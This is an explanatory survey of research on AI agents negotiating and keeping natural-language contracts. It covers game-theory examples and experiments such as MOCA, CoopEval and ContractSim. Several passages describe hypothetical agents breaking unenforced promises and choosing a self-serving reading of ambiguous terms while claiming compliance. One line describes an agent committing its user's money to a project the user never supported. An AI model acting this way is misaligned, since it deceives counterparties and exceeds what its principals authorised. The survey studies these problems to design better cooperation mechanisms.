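# Natural-language contracts between AI agents: negotiating, interpreting and keeping them

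## Why agents that would gain from cooperating need more than talk

A natural-language contract between AI agents is a set of terms, written in ordinary prose, that two or more agents have explicitly accepted and that determine what each must do or pay. The agents are programs built around a language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. The model receives a text description of its situation and answers in text. Surrounding software turns parts of the answer into commands to tools such as a browser or a payment service, then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step.

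One model can serve many people at once. Chan and colleagues describe agent instances, each with its own user, history, memory and tools, so two instances of the same model can be on opposite sides of a sale. The "self-interest" of such agents comes from acting for different principals, the economists' word for the people or firms that agents represent. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, give the example of someone who shares their banking credentials with an agent. That person does not want the agent to give the money to charity on its own initiative, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked nicely. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that even if every agent is aligned with its own user, agents can still come into conflict wherever their users' interests diverge.

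### The dilemma in numbers

The basic problem is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two agents collect data for their users from the same free web service. An agent cooperates if it keeps its requests to a level the service can handle, and defects if it sends as many as possible. The numbers below represent how well each agent's user does.

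| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A defects** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Agent A does better by defecting, whatever agent B does. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 point each, although both would have got 2 by cooperating.

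Language models fall into traps of this kind. Hammond and colleagues report results from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which 15 models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced model kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents, but it shows that fluent conversation did not reliably prevent collapse.

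Suppose the agents can talk before they choose, and each promises to cooperate. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, the payoffs in the table stay the same. An agent whose partner believes the promise still gets 3 by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. An agent that intends to defect also has reason to make the promise, because it does better with a trusting partner than with a wary one. Honest and dishonest agents therefore send the same message, and the listener learns nothing from it. Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" when sending it doesn't change the payoffs or bind anyone.

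Cheap talk can help when agents have the same preferences. Hammond and colleagues note that one agent can then announce its intended action and the others can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. For example, two agents that only need to use the same file format can agree on one in a single exchange. Talk becomes less reliable when an agent can gain by misleading a listener that trusts it.

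One assumption behind the argument for defection is that the agents will meet only once. Agents that expect to meet again may cooperate now so that others will cooperate with them later, and reputation can give strangers a similar reason to cooperate. Wyse and colleagues doubt that AI agents can rely on this, because anyone can start and terminate them at will, which leaves no stable identity for a reputation to attach to. Chan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called identity binding, which links an agent to a human or company that can answer for its actions.

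The argument also assumes that the two choices are independent. Some decision theorists reject this assumption for agents that closely resemble each other. Hammond and colleagues discuss this view under the heading of evidential reasoning. If my opponent reasons as I do, my cooperating is a sign that it will cooperate too. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating yields 2*q* on average and defecting yields *q* + 3(1 − *q*), or 3 − 2*q*, so cooperating is better only when *q* exceeds three quarters. Whether an agent should consider the resemblance at all is disputed, since its own choice does not cause the other's. Many experiments pair a model with a copy of itself, so any cooperation they find may not carry over to agents from different makers.

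Finally, the numbers may leave out something that influences the agent, such as a trained reluctance to lie. It takes experiments to find out how often language models break promises that nobody enforces.

### Paying first, and trusting what comes after

In the prisoner's dilemma both sides move at once, but in much of economic life one side pays or invests first. The other side can then walk away or demand better terms, which is known as the hold-up problem. Wyse and colleagues give the everyday example of a person who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year, and who until then has little more than the builder's word.

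Hold-up can happen even under a contract. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the revised text of his Nobel lecture in economics, describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but the parties cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine and more expensive to burn, and the contract may well allow the mine to deliver it. The plant can ask to renegotiate, but it has no good alternative supplier, so the mine can demand a high price for the switch without breaching the contract. Because the plant's owners can foresee this, they may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport every year. The harm from hold-up thus includes good investments that people never make, which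 no record of broken promises would show.

The customer and the power plant lack a credible commitment, a promise that the other side has good reason to believe because the one making it cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. In escrow, for example, a buyer pays a neutral third party, who releases the money only when the goods arrive. The seller does not have to trust the buyer to pay later, because the buyer has already handed over the money. Chan and colleagues call escrow a commitment device, along with legal contracts and the assurance contracts behind crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter, which collect pledges only if enough people pledge.

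They also see limits. If the device alters the agent so that it will take the promised action, the user can still shut the agent down. An agent that has misunderstood its user may commit the user's money to a project the user never supported. The ability to make binding promises also lets an agent make binding threats, a danger Hammond and colleagues discuss.

### Why contracts have gaps

Hart describes a complete contract as one in which everything that can ever happen is written down. He observes that actual contracts are badly worded and ambiguous, and leave out important things. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties to this seemingly complete deal surely did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten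 peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several reasons for such gaps. Some are matters of effort. People fail to think of a contingency, or decide that a clause for it isn't worth the effort of drafting. A tireless software agent might reduce these gaps. Other reasons have little to do with effort. A court may be unable to verify whether an event occurred, however carefully the clause describes it. The parties may prefer to leave a matter open until they know more, and then renegotiate it or let an adjudicator settle it. A party with private information may also keep quiet about a contingency because raising it would reveal that information, and agents that bargain hard for their users would have the same motive.

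Human contracts work despite their gaps because they have a lot of outside support. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker, each hired to carry boxes across a room. After the deal is made, a vase appears in the path. A robot that is rewarded for moving boxes and not penalized for breaking things will ignore the vase. The worker walks around it, although her contract does not mention vases either. She knows that courts, employers and other people treat care for the surroundings as part of the job, and that if she breaks something she will lose money or reputation, or be embarrassed. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms. The comparison concerned how designers specify rewards for AI systems, and it predates today's language-model agents, which have learned about vases and contracts from text. But knowing what a reasonable worker would do does not by itself give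 an agent a reason to do it when its user would gain from a shortcut.

### What a contract can change

One of the jobs a contract can do is coordinate expectations. When a seller's agent and a buyer's agent agree that the lorry will come to the rear entrance on Tuesday morning, their goals are the same, and the text is useful even if it never reaches a court.

A contract can also change payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each agent could agree to pay a fine *f* if it promises to cooperate and then defects. Defecting would then yield 3 − *f* against a cooperator and 1 − *f* against a defector, while cooperating would yield 2 and 0 respectively. Any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice in both cases. If only half of breaches are detected, the fine has to exceed 2. Side payments, which transfer payoff between the agents depending on what they do, can have the same effect.

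Third, a contract can give an outsider, such as a person or program that collects fines, something to enforce. Wyse and colleagues treat this as a contract's central purpose, because an external authority cannot step in correctly unless it knows the terms, and a contract records them in a form that all parties can observe and sign.

When researchers report that agents cooperated more after making a contract, the improvement may have come through any of these routes. The agents may only have had a shared plan to follow, or they may have faced an automatic penalty, and these two cases would support different conclusions about what happens once the penalty is gone.

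### What prose adds, and what it costs

Machines could make agreements long before language models existed. In an auction, software submits a price and a quantity. A smart contract is a program that makes a payment once its conditions are met, and it runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. Such agreements need no interpretation, but their uses are limited. Chan and colleagues note that many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and that a smart contract cannot be used without a reliable digital connection to those facts.

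Ordinary language can express more kinds of terms. It can state contingencies ("if the road floods, deliver the next day") and qualitative duties ("keep the garden tidy"). It can also provide for events that nobody has listed, by requiring reasonable care or notice of anything unusual. The parties still need evidence that the terms were kept, such as an inspection of the garden.

Agreements in natural language can be ambiguous. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) describes a trade-off: a small vocabulary can give each word a precise meaning but can express little, while a broad one lets agents explain themselves at length but doesn't guarantee that they mean the same thing. In this account, sender and receiver each have an internal language, and an offer has effect only to the extent that it overlaps with what the receiver accepts. Burgess's argument is conceptual and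 he does not test it on language models, but the same problem could easily arise between them. One agent might promise a translation "promptly" and mean within a week, while the other understands it as within two days. If their interests are opposed, an agent that would gain by defecting can also choose the reading that lets it do so and claim to have complied.

### Cheap agreements

Much of the interest in these contracts comes from a forecast that AI agents could make transactions cheaper. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the cost of using markets helps to explain why firms exist. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could do the work behind that cost, including learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, at very low marginal cost. Many more transactions would then be worthwhile. But they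 also warn that making it easier to apply for jobs may flood employers with applications and make it harder to pick the right candidate, and they leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. He imagines personal agents that strike bargains too small for people to bother with, which he calls "hyper-granular contracting". For example, a delivery truck's agent would compare the cost of a detour with a "clean air fee" payable to the residents of a street, one of whom has a child with asthma.

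Both works are predictions, and both mainly concern the cost of reaching an agreement. Lower bargaining costs don't reduce the gain from breaking the agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent still gets 3 for breaking a promise and 2 for keeping it, even if the promise took only a millisecond to negotiate. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make enforcement cheaper, although the market designs they work through are mostly about matching people and protecting private information. Krier concedes that if the trucking company refuses to pay the fee, there must be a court with the power to make it pay. He also accepts that enforcing some of these contracts might cost more than they are worth, and suggests automated escrow and reputation systems for such cases. Escrow would secure the fee, since the company would have to put up the money before the truck entered the street. It would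 help less with a promise to switch off the engine while unloading, because somebody has to observe whether the promise is kept. A reputation system works only if the company cannot replace its agent with a new one that has a clean record.

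## Contracts that pay agents to cooperate

The simplest contract that can resolve a social dilemma penalizes defecting. Suppose the two agents that collect data from the same web service sign a contract with a single term, under which an agent that sends too many requests pays the other *t* points. If both send too many, the payments cancel.

If B cooperates, the payment works like the fine described earlier, and A does better by cooperating when *t* exceeds 1. If B defects, A gets *t* by cooperating, since B has to pay, and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is again better when *t* exceeds 1. The same holds for B. Any payment above 1 therefore makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other agent does, which game theorists call a dominant action. With *t* = 2 the payoffs become:

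| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 2, B gets 1 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1, B gets 2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The total in each cell is the same as before, because a side payment only moves points between the agents. A fine collected by an outsider would take points away from the pair. At *t* = 2, an agent that cooperates gets 2 points even if its partner defects, so it no longer has to trust the partner to cooperate, though it still has to trust that the payment will arrive.

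Both agents have reason to sign, because without the contract they would both defect and get 1 point each, and with it they get 2. It matters that both must sign. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by the economists Jackson and Wilkie that side payments don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player can commit to them without the other's consent.

Payments can also buy help that the recipient could not otherwise repay. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the first player can take an action that gives the second player 10 points and itself nothing, or a different action that earns itself 1 point. The second player's actions don't affect the first player's payoff, so the second player cannot return the favour, however often they meet. But if the second player promises to pay 5 points for the helpful action, both end up with 5. This only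 works if the agents hold something that both value, such as money. Tewolde and colleagues note that an item with sentimental value loses much of its worth when it changes hands.

### What the theory guarantees

Much of the theory of such contracts for AI agents comes from reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked whether selfish learners would cooperate if they could sign binding agreements to transfer reward. Their worked example uses the same dilemma, but subtracts 3 points from every payoff and sets the payment at 1.5. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) published a journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

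The general setting is a Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the current state and everyone's actions. The game then moves to a new state. A contract specifies a transfer to or from each agent for every state and combination of actions, and these transfers always add up to zero. It can also include a one-off transfer on signing.

Christoffersen and colleagues add a contracting stage before play starts. One designated agent proposes a contract, and all agents then accept or reject it. If anyone rejects it, the agents play the original game. If everyone accepts, they play the same game with the same actions, but the contract's transfers are added to their rewards at every step.

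Their main theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this extended game maximises the agents' total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy from any point in the game, including points that play never reaches. This rules out threats that an agent would not carry out, such as a threat never to clean a polluted river even if a contract makes cleaning profitable.

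The proof depends on how much the proposer can keep. The other agents will reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can get at most the highest total the agents can achieve together, minus what the others would earn without a contract. It can reach this limit with a contract that combines a penalty large enough to deter any departure from the best joint plan with a signing payment that transfers the others' gains to the proposer. A selfish proposer then wants the total to be as large as possible, because it keeps the whole surplus.

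In the data-collection example, the highest possible total is 4 points, and B would get 1 without a contract. A can propose a contract that heavily penalizes defecting and transfers 1 point from B to A on signing. Both then cooperate, and A ends up with 3 points and B with 1. If B refuses because it gains nothing, A can offer it slightly more. Christoffersen and colleagues say that this division doesn't matter in many tasks, such as coordinating a fleet of robots, but is clearly unfair in others. They suggest that a system designer could make it fairer by limiting the size of transfers, though this might reduce the total.

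The theorem depends on demanding assumptions. Every agent must see the full state of the game, and contracts must be able to set a transfer for every state and every combination of actions. The permitted transfers must also be as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. The range of terms can be much smaller if the next state always reveals who deviated, since transfers then only need to depend on the states before and after each move. The assumption of full observation fails if an agent can exceed its request limit without anyone noticing.

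The guarantee of a maximal total also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If several agents can propose them at different times, an agent may use its own contract to steer the game towards a state where it would gain more by rejecting the next proposal, and then demand better terms. This is a serious restriction, because most bargaining lets either side make an offer.

### Learning to propose and accept

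Learning agents may never find an equilibrium even when one exists. At the start of training, they respond poorly to every contract, including good ones, so a proposer may learn to treat a good contract as worthless and stop offering it. Christoffersen and colleagues designed a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, to avoid this. For the first nine tenths of training, MOCA imposes contracts at random, and the agents learn to play under each one. It then freezes that behaviour and trains the agents only to propose, accept and reject contracts.

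The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. The prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which agents decide how much to invest in a shared fund, involve a single decision. The other three unfold over many steps:

- In Harvest, agents eat apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so eating too many now leaves fewer for later.
- In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone clears waste from a river, but the agent that clears it earns nothing for the work.
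- In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars at a merge. Every step of delay costs the ambulance 100 points and each car only 1.

They compared MOCA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the game with contracts, and with three arrangements without contracts. In separate training, each agent pursued its own reward. In gifting, agents could give each other reward but could not commit to it in advance. In joint training, a single controller chose all the agents' actions to maximise their total reward.

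In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total at all three group sizes, while separate training and gifting led to defection. Ordinary training with contracts fell behind in the larger Harvest and Cleanup games. There MOCA did at least as well as joint training, and often much better, because joint training uses a single controller that has to search a huge space of combined actions. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because there was enough space and fruit for both. MOCA also fell short of joint training in the public goods game, but ordinary training with contracts did not.

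In these experiments, the researchers wrote the form of each contract by hand and left the agents only one number to negotiate. In Cleanup it was a payment of between 0 and 0.2 for each piece of waste removed, and in Harvest a charge of up to 10 for eating an apple in a sparse patch. Writing these contracts required knowing in advance which behaviour caused the problem. Christoffersen and colleagues say that choosing the relevant features by hand will not scale to more realistic settings. An agent that can describe terms in ordinary language might be able to choose them instead.

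### First trials with language models

In *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) used formal contracts with language-model agents in the video game Minecraft. They adapted Voyager, an existing agent that plays Minecraft by prompting a language model. The agents first negotiated a contract by exchanging messages. They then acted in the game and revised their behaviour over repeated attempts, using their own assessment and feedback from a judge that applied the contract.

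In Double-Vein, one of the test games, two players, Gizmo and Glitch, mined iron and diamonds that were worth different amounts to each of them. In a published negotiation, Gizmo proposed to mine all the iron, leave the diamonds to Glitch and hand over 10 emeralds at the end. Gizmo's 12 pieces of iron were worth 48 emeralds to it, and Glitch's 6 diamonds were worth 30 to Glitch. Glitch asked for 14 emeralds and claimed that this would make them equal, although it would have left Gizmo with 34 and Glitch with 44. Gizmo worked out that 9 would give each of them 39. Glitch then argued that diamonds take more effort to mine and asked for 11, and Gizmo accepted. The contract was two English sentences, one dividing the work and the other setting the payment.

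Under both of the contracts that Yocum and colleagues present for Double-Vein, each ore went to the player that valued it more, which gave the best total. In their version of Cleanup, giant mushrooms regrew only when a river held fewer than seven blocks of slime. One contract kept each player to a single job and produced the highest total. Another had the players swap jobs regularly, which reduced the gain, but they still did better than players without a contract.

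These results are thin. The workshop paper and Yocum's 2024 master's thesis of the same title both describe their work as an initial study with preliminary experiments. The baseline was play without contracting, so the improvement could have come from agreeing on a plan, from the payment or from the judge's feedback. In Double-Vein, much of it may have come simply from agents learning who valued which ore.

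Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, ran a more tightly controlled test with GPT-4 agents. They returned to fixed-form contracts with one number left open, and a program made the transfers after each round. In ten runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the combined reward rose from 20 without contracts to 60 with them. In ten runs of a public goods game, it rose from 60 to 84, and all the agents ended up contributing fully in 80% of runs. In one run that fell short, an agent refused every contract and contributed nothing, and the others gradually copied it.

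In Harvest, contracts raised the total by a third and made the apples last an average of 18 rounds instead of 13, though Yan and colleagues did only five runs per condition. When only half the agents could use contracts, those agents earned more than the others, who responded by harvesting more aggressively. Contracts can therefore help the agents who make them without resolving conflict with the agents left out.

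Agents performed worse when Yan and colleagues let them choose their partners and set how long a contract would last. The researchers had expected agents to do better with more freedom to design contracts. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models may handle more complicated terms, but the result shows that more expressive contracts are not always better.

### How CoopEval compares contracts with the alternatives

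CoopEval is a much larger test that compares contracts with other ways of sustaining cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues used six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and the small open model Qwen3-30B. Every model played with every other model and with copies of itself, and each combination ran three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1, so that models would be less likely to repeat a memorised answer.

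The agents played four games. The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as above. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise the seller with the lower price earns that price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other until both prices are 2. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to contribute to a fund that grows by half and is then split equally. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money while the recipient decides, without seeing that choice, whether to share the returns.

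Contracting takes place in steps:

1. Each agent proposes a contract, which is a list with one whole number per action. A positive number means that a player who takes the action receives that many points from the others, and a negative number means that it pays them.
2. The agents see all the proposals and mark the ones they approve of. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and chance breaks ties.
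3. Each agent decides whether to sign the winning contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs.
4. The agents play the game once, and the program adds the payments to their scores.

For example, an agent could create the contract from the start of this section by proposing +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. If both agents cooperate, the payments cancel. If one agent defects, it pays 1 point for defecting and 1 for its partner's cooperation, so *t* is 2.

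The alternatives to contracts are repetition, reputation and mediation. In repetition, the same players face each other every round, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and they see what happened in the last three rounds. In reputation, partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's record. Tewolde and colleagues tested one version that shows only the partner's own recent games and another that also shows the records of the partner's past opponents. In mediation, a player can let a program choose its action, and the program's choice depends on how many players have delegated to it. The agents propose and vote on the program's rules, as they do with contracts. One possible rule is to cooperate if everyone delegates and defect otherwise.

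To compare games with different payoffs, Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games in this table are their published averages, converted to the same scale.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Public goods | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
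| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with opponents' records | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its decisions, though much less in the public goods game. Contracts raised the average to 0.80, the highest of any mechanism. Their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game. The two mechanisms had similar results in the other three games, and repetition beat both in the trust game.

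Reputation did surprisingly little outside the trust game, even though the agents in CoopEval could not escape a bad record by starting afresh, the problem that Wyse and colleagues raised. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Information about earlier opponents made the results worse, perhaps because the models struggled with long histories.

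The last column comes from a calculation called replicator dynamics, a simple model of evolution. It starts with equal numbers of each model and then, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of models that earn more. This stands in for users switching to agents that do better for them. Without a mechanism the more cooperative models die out, and the average falls to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts it rises to about 1. (The method needs results for fixed pairings of models, so it does not apply to reputation.)

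Contracts therefore have an advantage over repetition in mixed populations that still include weaker models, but not after selection is complete. Mixed populations are arguably the more realistic case while people use agents of very different quality. The calculation also only changes the shares of six existing models, so it doesn't include new agents built to exploit others' contracts, which Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work.

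The averages also don't show the large transfers between agents. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Both figures vary a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. So a population can come close to the best total even when one member would have been better off without a contract.

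### Why some contracts are harder to design

Tewolde and colleagues also checked whether the proposed contracts would have worked, including those that lost the vote. In the public goods game, 94% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any other action whatever the others did, and sometimes better. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. In the trust game, which was much harder, 83% of Claude's proposals made mutual cooperation stable, compared with 50% to 67% of the other models' proposals. In the traveler's dilemma, Claude's contracts tended to meet a weaker standard, under which cooperating is best only if the other player cooperates too.

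The payoffs may partly explain these differences. A two-player contract's effect depends on the gap between the number for cooperating and the number for defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, a gap of 2 is enough. A gap of exactly 1 leaves an agent indifferent, so mutual cooperation is stable but agents have no incentive to choose it. This mistake may explain Qwen's failures in the game. In the public goods game, defecting gains a player only half a point, so any whole-number reward for contributing is enough. But in the trust game, a recipient who keeps the returns gets 20 points instead of 10, so the gap has to be at least 10. A model that copies a modest payment from a familiar example will fail there. A contract for the traveler's dilemma needs suitable numbers for four different prices.

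The vote made up for many bad proposals because a group needs only one good contract. In most games, though not in the trust game with contracts, 70% to 90% of groups had at least one proposal that every agent approved. Agents signed the winning contract at even higher rates, and choosing an action was then easy. But with mediation, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best choice.

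The stag hunt is a simpler game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, and neither gains by defecting if it expects the other to take part. GPT-4o and Qwen solved it with every mechanism except contracts. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

### Why mutual defection remains possible

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all of these mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. Their Theorem 1 shows that if every player prefers some outcome to a stable one, such as mutual defection, the players can obtain the better payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium under contracts, mediation, repetition or the fuller version of reputation. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round.

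The proof for contracts constructs one that pays each agent for doing its part in the better outcome. The payment comes from each of the other agents and is larger than anything an agent could gain by deviating. Every agent proposes this contract, approves only this contract, signs it and does its part. If a different contract wins or someone refuses to sign, they all go back to defecting. Under the contract, doing one's part is a dominant action, and the payments cancel when everyone does it. No agent can gain by deviating from this plan at any stage.

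But the theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. Suppose A and B each expect the other to reject every contract and defect. Signing then changes nothing, because the contract needs both signatures, and each agent's best move in the original game is to defect. Both reject the contract and defect, and neither can do better by changing course alone.

This seems to conflict with the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, which rules out all bad equilibria, but the two arguments treat the vote differently. The theorem's proof assumes that an agent accepts any contract that would leave it better off, as though its vote alone decided the outcome. That assumption fails when several agents vote at once and each expects another to refuse. Such a contract gives agents a way to cooperate, but they still have to expect each other to accept it.

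Whether they will do so has to be tested by experiment. The same theorem covers both the fuller reputation system, which averaged 0.23, and contracts, which averaged 0.80, so it cannot explain the gap between them. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to categorize the reasons that some models gave for their choices. Under every mechanism, the most common reasons concerned the model's own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. A model's stated reasons may not reveal what produced its decision, but this pattern is consistent with agents cooperating to increase their own payoffs.

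### Designing a contract and keeping it

In CoopEval, once all the players have signed a contract, the program changes their scores automatically, so no player can refuse to pay. A player can still defect, but it then pays the agreed amount. Payment is also automatic in the reinforcement-learning experiments, and Christoffersen and colleagues say that their setting has no concept of "breaking" a contract. The results therefore measure how well agents design, choose and accept contracts when payment is certain, not whether an agent that owes 2 points would pay them if it had a choice.

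CoopEval also uses very little natural language. A proposal is a data record such as {"A0": 1, "A1": -1}, which makes it a programmatic contract. The software turns each record into a standard English sentence when it shows the proposals to the other agents, but no agent writes a term in its own words, and nobody has to interpret one. The program always has a record of each player's action, so there are no disputes about the facts. The agents exchange no messages. Each makes one proposal without seeing the others' proposals, and it cannot explain its offer, ask for a change or make a counteroffer.

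## Negotiating the terms

The agents in CoopEval could see everyone's payoffs, but negotiators usually know less. A buyer knows what the goods are worth to it, a seller knows what they cost, and each has a reason to keep that figure private. They have to exchange messages to find terms that suit both.

Earlier tests of bargaining between language models removed much of this difficulty. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gave two models a setting, such as a landlord and a tenant discussing a lease, and one or two issues to settle, such as the rent. Each model had a private table listing its payoff for every possible outcome. They had ten rounds to agree, and both got nothing if they failed. When two copies of the same model negotiated, they reached the same terms in 28% of games for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude 2. The models struggled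 most in games where both sides could gain, for instance by each giving way on the issue it cared less about.

A model in those games could read the value of a deal from its table. A contract for repeated deliveries has no such table, because its value depends on how prices and stocks change while it runs and on what the parties do. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a test in which agents have to work out that value themselves.

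### How ContractSim stages a negotiation

One agent is a customer and the other is a caterer. The customer has a budget of $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta and one soup in each of five production weeks. Its instructions include how much each dish is worth to it. The caterer's instructions contain its recipes, its starting money, and the odds that ingredients will become more expensive, fail to arrive or spoil. Neither agent sees the other's instructions.

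The talks last up to 50 rounds, and the customer writes first in each. On its turn, an agent can send a message, attach a formal contract or walk away. Only the customer can accept a contract, and it has to be the one the caterer proposed in the previous round. To agree to the customer's terms, the caterer has to send them back as its own proposal. Agents write contracts in their own words and can include any terms they like, but each contract has to state the price of every dish, the quantities for every production week and the amount of every payment.

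A signed contract runs for 11 weeks. The customer pays in the six odd weeks and the caterer delivers in the five even ones. In a production week, some leftover ingredients may spoil. The caterer then orders more at that week's prices, pays for the whole order even if part of it fails to arrive, and cooks what it can. The parties cannot talk after signing, the customer cannot get a refund, and no program collects what either side owes.

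If the talks fail, the customer buys its minimum meals elsewhere for exactly what they are worth to it, so it gains nothing. The caterer keeps its starting money and also gains nothing. Both sides can therefore measure any contract against a gain of zero.

Sajja and Zimmermann created six environments by combining three levels of randomness (none, low and high) with two levels of wealth. In the poorer version, the caterer starts with $20 and the dishes are worth $12, $6 and $3 to the customer. In the richer version, the caterer starts with $40 and the dishes are worth $20, $10 and $5.

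### A contract worked through

In the poorer environment without randomness, mozzarella and basil always cost $1 a unit and tomatoes cost $2. Everything the caterer orders arrives, and nothing spoils.

| Dish | Ingredients | Cost to the caterer | Value to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | Mozzarella, basil, tomato | $4 | $12 |
| Pasta | Mozzarella, basil | $2 | $6 |
| Soup | Tomato | $2 | $3 |
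| One of each | | $8 | $21 |

Any price between $8 and $21 for one of each dish leaves both sides better off. At $14, the customer gains $7 per production week and the caterer gains $6. Over five production weeks, the customer pays $70 and gains $35, while the caterer gains $30. The contract might require the caterer to deliver one of each dish in weeks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the customer to pay $14 in each of weeks 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and nothing in week 11.

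The timing of the payments matters as much as the price. Suppose the customer pays the whole $70 in week 11 instead. The caterer spends $8 of its $20 in week 2 and another $8 in week 4. That leaves $4 in week 6, which is not enough to buy the ingredients. The caterer cannot carry out this contract, even though the prices and the total are the same as before.

The first version of the contract works, but both sides could gain more. A second pizza each week would cost the caterer $4 and be worth $12 to the customer. If the customer paid $8 for it, each side would gain another $4 a week, bringing the customer's total gain to $55 and the caterer's to $50. The $14 contract is therefore not Pareto-efficient, because another contract could make one party better off without making the other worse off. To improve it, the agents have to find out by talking that extra pizzas are the best thing to add,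 although the customer doesn't know what a pizza costs to make and the caterer doesn't know what it is worth to the customer.

### Measuring the quality of a contract

Sajja and Zimmermann compare contracts written in free prose by treating each one as a constraint on what the parties jointly do. A separate language model translated the prose into this form. A complete record of the 11 weeks, with every payment, order and delivery, either meets the constraint or violates it. A policy is a rule that determines an agent's action in every situation it might face, and a joint policy is a pair of policies, one for each agent. A joint policy complies with a contract if the record it produces has at least a 95% probability of meeting the constraint. The policies have to be judged as a pair because the caterer's ability to deliver may depend on the customer's payments.

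This definition also covers incomplete contracts. A contract may leave the parties a choice, so that many joint policies comply with it. It may also become impossible to satisfy, for example when half an order fails to arrive and the text doesn't cover short deliveries.

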